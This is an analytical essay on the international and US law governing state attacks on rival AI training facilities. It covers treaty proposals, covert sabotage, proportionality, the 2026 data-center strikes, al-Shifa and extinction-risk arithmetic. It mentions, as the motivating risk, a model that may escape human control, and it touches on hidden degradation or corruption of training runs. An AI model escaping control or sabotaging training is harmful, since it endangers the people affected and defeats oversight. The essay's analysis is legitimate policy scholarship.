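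A decision by the UN Security Council needs nine of its 15 votes and can be vetoed by any of the five permanent members, who include the United States and China. A permanent member must abstain when it is a party to a dispute that the Council is trying to settle peacefully, but this rule does not apply to decisions to use force. Either country could therefore block action against its own AI projects, and probably would. The Council could more plausibly act against a smaller country that no permanent member wished to protect.

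A treaty could authorize action in advance. In a 2023 essay in *TIME*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, backed by international agreements. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement, and should fear a breach of the halt more than a war between nations. The essay made the idea of bombing data centers widely known but did not explain which legal body would decide that a data center was rogue.

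MIRI's 2025 draft agreement, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would limit the size of training runs and set up inspections. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage and military force, against a project heading for superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. Under this agreement, members would know beforehand which activities could lead to an attack, which they would not if each government judged for itself.

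Such a treaty would have some legal force for countries that joined. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state's valid consent makes an act lawful toward that state, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent in advance to force that it opposes when the time comes. The UN Charter also takes priority over other treaties, so members could not simply agree to ignore Article 2(4).

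A treaty could not remove the rights of countries that refused to join. The draft agreement would let members act against these countries too, but an attack would still need the Security Council's approval or a valid claim of self-defense. A treaty therefore helps least in Yudkowsky's example, a data center in a country outside the agreement.

The clearest legal benefit of a treaty would be that members could take countermeasures against a member that broke a limit on training, because the breach would be an unlawful act against them. These might include cyber sabotage below the level of force, with notice and in proportion to the breach. Members could also write different enforcement rules into the treaty, which would then replace the general ones.

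No AI agreement in force in December 2026 appears to authorize an attack on a training facility. No government has adopted MIRI's draft agreement. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, does not require its members to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it gives them no power to disable another country's AI systems. A state that attacked a rival's project today would have to rely on general international law on the use of force.

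A state that attacked a training facility would probably act alone or with a few allies, which is faster and more secret than going through the Security Council or a treaty body. But it would then be deciding for itself whether the attack was justified, using intelligence that others could not check. The attacks on nuclear programs showed that such intelligence is often wrong.

### Approval at home: the American example

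A government also needs authority under its own law. In the United States, the president can approve covert action by signing a finding, a document stating that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy goals and is important to national security. The president must normally inform the congressional intelligence committees before the operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only eight senior members of Congress. The committees can object or try to cut off funding, but they cannot veto the operation. A finding cannot authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a federal statute.

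A 2018 law treats secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, which are exempt from the rules on covert action. The military could therefore sabotage a foreign training run without a presidential finding, although it has to report sensitive cyber operations to the armed services committees. Which officials and legislators learn of an operation may depend on whether the CIA or the military carries it out.

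An overt attack may count as war. The U.S. Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war but makes the president commander-in-chief. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days to withdraw them safely. Presidents of both parties have disputed these limits. The Carnegie Endowment describes how American lawyers and policymakers argued over whether the 2026 campaign against Iran was a "war", because the answer affected whether it was legal under U.S. law.

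In practice, a president can begin an overt attack without a vote in Congress. Hathaway (2023) finds that presidents have relied more and more on claims of self-defense, which let them appeal to their own constitutional powers when congressional approval is weak or missing. Self-defense also sounds like a justification under international law, so a president who called a rival's AI project an imminent threat could use the claim under both domestic and international law, though the legal tests differ.

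The two routes differ mainly in who can object, and when. A few legislators may learn of covert sabotage beforehand, but they cannot discuss it in public. The whole country learns of a missile strike, usually after it has happened, and Congress can then debate whether to continue. Secrecy therefore makes sabotage easier to start and perhaps easier to repeat. If sabotage led to a war with a nuclear power, most of Congress and the public would have had no part in the decision that began it.

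Domestic approval does not make an attack lawful under international law. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of its international obligations. A signed finding or a vote of Congress would protect American officials in American courts, but it would not reduce the facility owner's legal claims against the United States.

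## Proportionality and harm to civilians

A government with a legal ground for using force must still limit the harm it does. Lawyers use "proportionality" for two separate limits.

### Two tests with the same name

The first test comes from the law of self-defense and applies to the use of force as a whole. A state may use only as much force as it needs to stop or repel an armed attack. In April 1988, a mine badly damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf but killed nobody. The United States responded by destroying two Iranian oil complexes and attacking Iranian ships. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that the response was disproportionate.

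The second test comes from the law of armed conflict, which governs how wars are fought, and applies to each attack separately. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that an attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" it anticipates. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm.

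A strike can pass one test and fail the other. A missile that destroyed an army's data center on an empty site might hurt no civilians but still be illegal, because nobody had attacked the state that fired it. A country lawfully defending itself could still do excessive harm to civilians by bombing a data center. The rules on targets bind both sides, whoever started the war, according to another Just Security article.

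One missile fired at a rival's data center would probably be enough to start an armed conflict, and the rules that protect civilians from attack, including proportionality, would then apply. Hidden sabotage in peacetime probably would not start one, so those rules might not apply to it at all.

### When a data center is a military objective

An attacker must establish that its target is a military objective before it weighs civilian harm. A target qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, use or purpose (meaning its future use), and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

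To meet the first condition, the particular building has to serve an army, or be almost certain to do so later. A contract between the data center's owner and the army is not enough. Just Security gives storing military intelligence and training military AI as examples of uses that qualify. A facility that once trained a model an army now uses does not qualify if it no longer supports that model, because destroying the facility would not hinder the army's current operations.

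The danger that worries supporters of MAIM is irrelevant to this test. Suppose a company is training a model that may escape human control, in a data center that no army uses or has firm plans to use. That data center is a civilian object, even if a rival state thinks it threatens humanity, while a much less dangerous data center that an army uses to schedule fuel deliveries is a lawful target. The rival could argue that the company's government will turn the finished model into a weapon, but the contribution to military action must be real, not speculative.

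The United States defines military objectives more broadly than many other countries do, and includes some industries that sustain a war effort economically. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* examines this position in the case of Russian oil. On that view, a country at war might expose its AI industry to attack by relying on it for revenue.

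Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is unsure whether a data center is a military objective must treat it as civilian. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual contains a similar presumption. The attacker does not need to be certain, but it needs better evidence if a mistake would hurt many civilians.

### When one building has military and civilian users

The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) points out that the law has no "dual-use" category, though people often use the term for data centers that serve both civilians and the military. Every object is either civilian or a military objective. Under the prevailing view, a whole data center becomes a military objective if an army uses part of it in a way that qualifies.

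Governments and lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to the civilian part of a facility that the military also uses. Suppose an army uses a tenth of the servers in a building to train AI for its drones, and ordinary cloud customers use the rest. The United States and Israel hold that if an attacker cannot hit the military part of a building without damaging the rest, it need not count damage to the civilian part, though it must still count harm to people and to other buildings. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must count damage to the civilian servers as well.

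Under the ICRC's view, the choice of method is also a legal question. Just Security notes that if a cyber operation could cut off the army's servers and leave the others running, the attacker would have to consider using it instead of a missile.

Death, injury and physical damage count in judging proportionality, including indirect harm that an attacker could foresee, such as a hospital losing a critical service, but mere inconvenience does not. Losing access to bank accounts, for example, matters legally only if it leads to something worse, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a system's loss of function counts as harm when there is no physical damage, or whether data is an "object" that the law protects. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, part of a set of legal exercises on cyber operations, addresses the second question.

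If an army can quickly recover its data from another site, destroying one site gives the attacker only a small advantage, so less civilian harm is needed to make the attack disproportionate. The same should hold for a military training run that the developer can resume elsewhere.

### What civilians lost in the 2026 attacks

Iran's strikes in the Gulf interrupted banking, payments and food delivery, and some of Amazon's customers permanently lost data. Amazon said the damage covered several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). Keeping a second copy in the same region was therefore not always enough to prevent data loss.

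Ukraine's strikes on Yandex disrupted everyday life more widely. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A blogger in St. Petersburg could not access her money on the day her rent was due, and other people could not open their smart locks (Hindustan Times' *Russians locked out of bank accounts as Ukraine hits Yandex data centres*). The outages also affected airport websites and glucose monitors, according to the Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026). The monitors matter most legally because a person with diabetes could be injured if one failed.

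The strike on Vladimir also damaged local electrical substations and left parts of the city without power, and crews had to restore heating and water (Free Press Journal, *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*). In Ukraine, a Russian strike on a Kyiv data center disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households (Kyiv Independent, *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*, 2026).

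The direct toll was low at the Yandex sites. Nobody was hurt at Sasovo (Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*), and Yandex reported no injuries among its staff at Vladimir. This was partly luck. In July, Ukrainian drones hit two warehouse complexes of the online retailer Wildberries at night, killing eight people and injuring dozens, according to Meduza's *A legitimate target or a war crime?*

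### Whether the attacks were lawful

No public evidence shows that any army used the Amazon data centers that Iran hit. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep the US government's data inside the United States or on its military bases. Iranian state media said the attacks were meant "to identify the role" of the centers in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) argues that Iran's attacks were probably war crimes. Just Security concludes that the strikes were illegal if no army was using the sites or almost certain to use them, but that the public record is too thin for a firm verdict.

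A Tehran data center struck on March 11 was linked to Bank Sepah and held salary data for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. It is doubtful that delaying the Guard's wages would give an attacker a definite military advantage.

Ukraine's legal case depends on which of its explanations is right. President Volodymyr Zelensky described the first Yandex strike as a response in kind (Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026)). That alone would not make it lawful, because Russia and Ukraine both belong to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects.

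According to a Politico report summarized in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, Ukraine aimed to disrupt military planning and communications. The case for the strikes would be much stronger if Ukraine could show that the Russian military used these particular buildings. The report quotes Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of armed conflict, as saying that hosting bots or propaganda accounts would not be enough to justify the strikes. Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, thinks they probably broke the law.

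Ukraine would need separate evidence for each site. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* argues that sharing an owner does not make warehouses a single target, and the same reasoning applies to Yandex's data centers. If Ukraine wanted to slow Russian AI, it would also have to show that the AI served the military. This would be especially difficult for Sberbank's unfinished site at Balakovo, where the supercomputer was not yet running.

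The strike on the Sasovo data center shows how much else an attack on AI hardware can destroy. The site held tens of thousands of servers, according to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026), while its two supercomputers had fewer than 2,700 AI chips between them. An attack aimed at the supercomputers would still have cut off Russian Railways and the mobile operator MegaFon, both of which had disruptions after the strike.

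In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, the strategist OBrien (2026) expects governments to treat data centers as legitimate targets from now on, even in conflicts short of war. The digital rights group SMEX says data centers should not be lawful targets, and wants armies and companies to keep military work out of them.

### How the harm differs by method

| Method | People at or near the site | Services | Where the harm could spread |
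|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden degradation of a training run | No direct danger | Few or no outages | To anyone who relies on a damaged model |
| Cyberattack that shuts down the site | Little danger, unless it causes a fire or a local power failure | Down until the owner recovers | To other networks, if the malware escapes |
| Missile or drone strike | Danger to staff, neighbors and firefighters | Down for days to months | To shared power and heating, and through retaliation |

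Hidden sabotage is the method least likely to kill anyone immediately, but its later effects are the hardest to foresee. Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz but did little known damage elsewhere. NotPetya, malware that looked like ordinary ransomware, did far more. Russian military hackers released it in Ukraine in 2017 through an update to accounting software, and it spread to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and American hospitals. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

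A corrupted AI model could also cause harm once its owner distributed it. The saboteur would not know who would use the model or for what. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to count only the effects it can foresee, so serious harm from the model could fall outside the proportionality test. A state that takes civilian safety seriously would therefore prefer stopping a training run to changing what the model learns.

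Visible cyberattacks can be nearly as disruptive as missiles. A cyberattack on the power plant that supplies a data center, for example, could also cut power to homes and hospitals. The main advantage of a cyberattack over a missile is that the owner can often restore service without rebuilding anything.

### Whether to put large data centers far from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centers in remote areas, as the nuclear powers did with many of their missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, also point out that where data centers are built in peacetime may determine the risk to civilians in war.

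The strike on Vladimir supports the proposal. The data center was in the city, and the strike also damaged the local power supply. A remote site with its own power would avoid most of that damage. Training is also better suited to remote sites than many other kinds of computing, because it does not need to be close to users.

But most of the civilian harm in 2026 came from lost services, which building data centers far from cities does not prevent. The blogger who could not pay her rent lived hundreds of kilometers from the Yandex sites. Separating AI training from ordinary cloud services would have helped her more than moving both to the countryside. South Korea keeps sensitive military files in a dedicated defense data center, and Just Security reports that civilian services were unaffected when North Korea attacked it. Ukraine protected some services by moving important government and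 banking systems abroad in 2022.

Separating training from customer services would cost companies money, because they save by using the same buildings and chips for both. It could also make an attack more tempting, since a government that might hesitate to bomb a site that supports hospitals would have fewer reasons to spare a remote facility that only trains AI. Supporters of MAIM see this as an advantage because it makes the threat of attack more believable. An owner that expected an attack might prefer to shield its AI chips by mixing them with civilian services, but that would conflict with its government's duty to take feasible steps to protect its own civilians.

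*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centers out. This would limit the services lost in any one strike, but an attacker determined to stop a project would have to hit more places, each with its own staff and neighbors. Dispersal is probably the better protection for cloud services, although a large training facility would put fewer civilians at risk if it were on a remote site used for nothing else.

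### The al-Shifa factory

On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Two weeks earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. The US government said the factory was linked to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, and to the production of the nerve agent VX.

The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the factory. The CIA said it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. According to the 9/11 Commission, National Security Adviser Sandy Berger asked what officials would say if they spared the factory and nerve gas was then released in the New York subway. The potential harm was so great that modest evidence seemed enough to justify the strike.

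The evidence became weaker after the strike. Officials first said that the factory made no medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main suppliers of them. A chemist hired by the owner found no trace of EMPTA in new samples. The US government froze the owner's American assets but released them in 1999 when he sued. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, although Berger and other officials still defended the decision.

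The missiles hit in the evening, when the factory was almost empty, and killed a night watchman. Judged only by direct deaths, the attack was very precise, but the loss of medicines may have killed many more people. Werner Daum, a former German ambassador to Sudan, guessed that several tens of thousands died. Nobody has counted these deaths, however, and Sudan could replace some of the drugs with imports.

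Sudan asked the United Nations to inspect the ruins, but the United States opposed an investigation. An inspection before the strike might have answered the question without hurting anyone, though it could also have given the owners time to remove evidence. The 9/11 Commission thought the weak case for the strike probably made American leaders more reluctant to use force against bin Laden later. So a mistaken attack can also make it harder to respond to a real threat.

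A training facility would be even easier to misjudge than al-Shifa, where investigators could test the soil for a particular chemical. No such test exists for what a data center's chips are computing.

### Whether preventing extinction justifies almost any damage

Hendrycks and colleagues write that some leaders may defend attacks on data centers by arguing that it is worse to let one actor risk dominating or destroying the world. By this reasoning, if an AI project could kill everyone, almost any number of deaths in an attack would be a smaller loss.

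The argument has some force, because human extinction would be far worse than any attack on a data center. But a government has to weigh the attack against how much it would reduce the chance of extinction, not against extinction itself. With a world population of about 8 billion, the expected number of lives saved is 8 billion × the chance that the project causes extinction × the share of that chance the attack removes. The values below are invented.

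| Chance that the project causes extinction | Share of the risk the attack removes | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 400 million |
| 1% | 10% | 8 million |
| 0.1% | 10% | 800,000 |
| 3 in a million | 100% | 24,000 |

The last row uses a threshold from before the first nuclear test, when some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. That is a sensible limit for people deciding whether to run their own experiment. If it also justified attacks by outsiders, any government could claim the right to kill thousands of people over a danger that almost certainly did not exist.

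An attack also creates risks, such as nuclear war. A 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 500 million people would mean 5 million expected deaths. That is more than the number of lives the attack would save in either of the last two rows, and more than half the number in the second row.

An attack may remove only a very small share of the risk, because the owner can rebuild or continue in secret. Other developers, including the attacker's own, may also be building similar systems. A delay saves lives only if somebody uses it to make AI safer or to reach an agreement.

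Milder measures further weaken the case for an attack. Suppose that in the second row, inspections would remove 8 percent of the risk and an attack 10 percent. The attack would then save only an extra 2 percent, or 1.6 million expected lives, which is less than the 5 million lives lost in the attack. In the first row, this arithmetic would still justify an attack even if milder measures achieved most of what an attack could. The argument therefore works if the danger is both likely and largely preventable by force. But experts disagree widely about how likely the danger is, and the evidence on rebuilding makes it doubtful that force could largely prevent it.

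Even a government with good evidence for both could not rely on this calculation in law. The proportionality test in the law of armed conflict compares civilian harm with military advantage, and saving humanity from an accident is not a military advantage in the ordinary sense. The International Court of Justice came close to recognizing an exception for extreme cases in 1996, when it could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons if its survival is at stake. But the court was discussing self-defense, and it also held that the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons.

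The law also forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever the benefit. The extinction argument could at most excuse civilian harm that was a side effect of destroying a facility. It could not justify targeting the civilian researchers who work there, even though killing them might delay a project longer than destroying its chips.

A government that makes the argument should also be able to show that it has tried alternatives, such as sharing its evidence with the project's owner and offering to accept the same inspections and limits on its own projects. If it refused to slow its own developers, other countries would have good reason to doubt that it was trying to prevent extinction.
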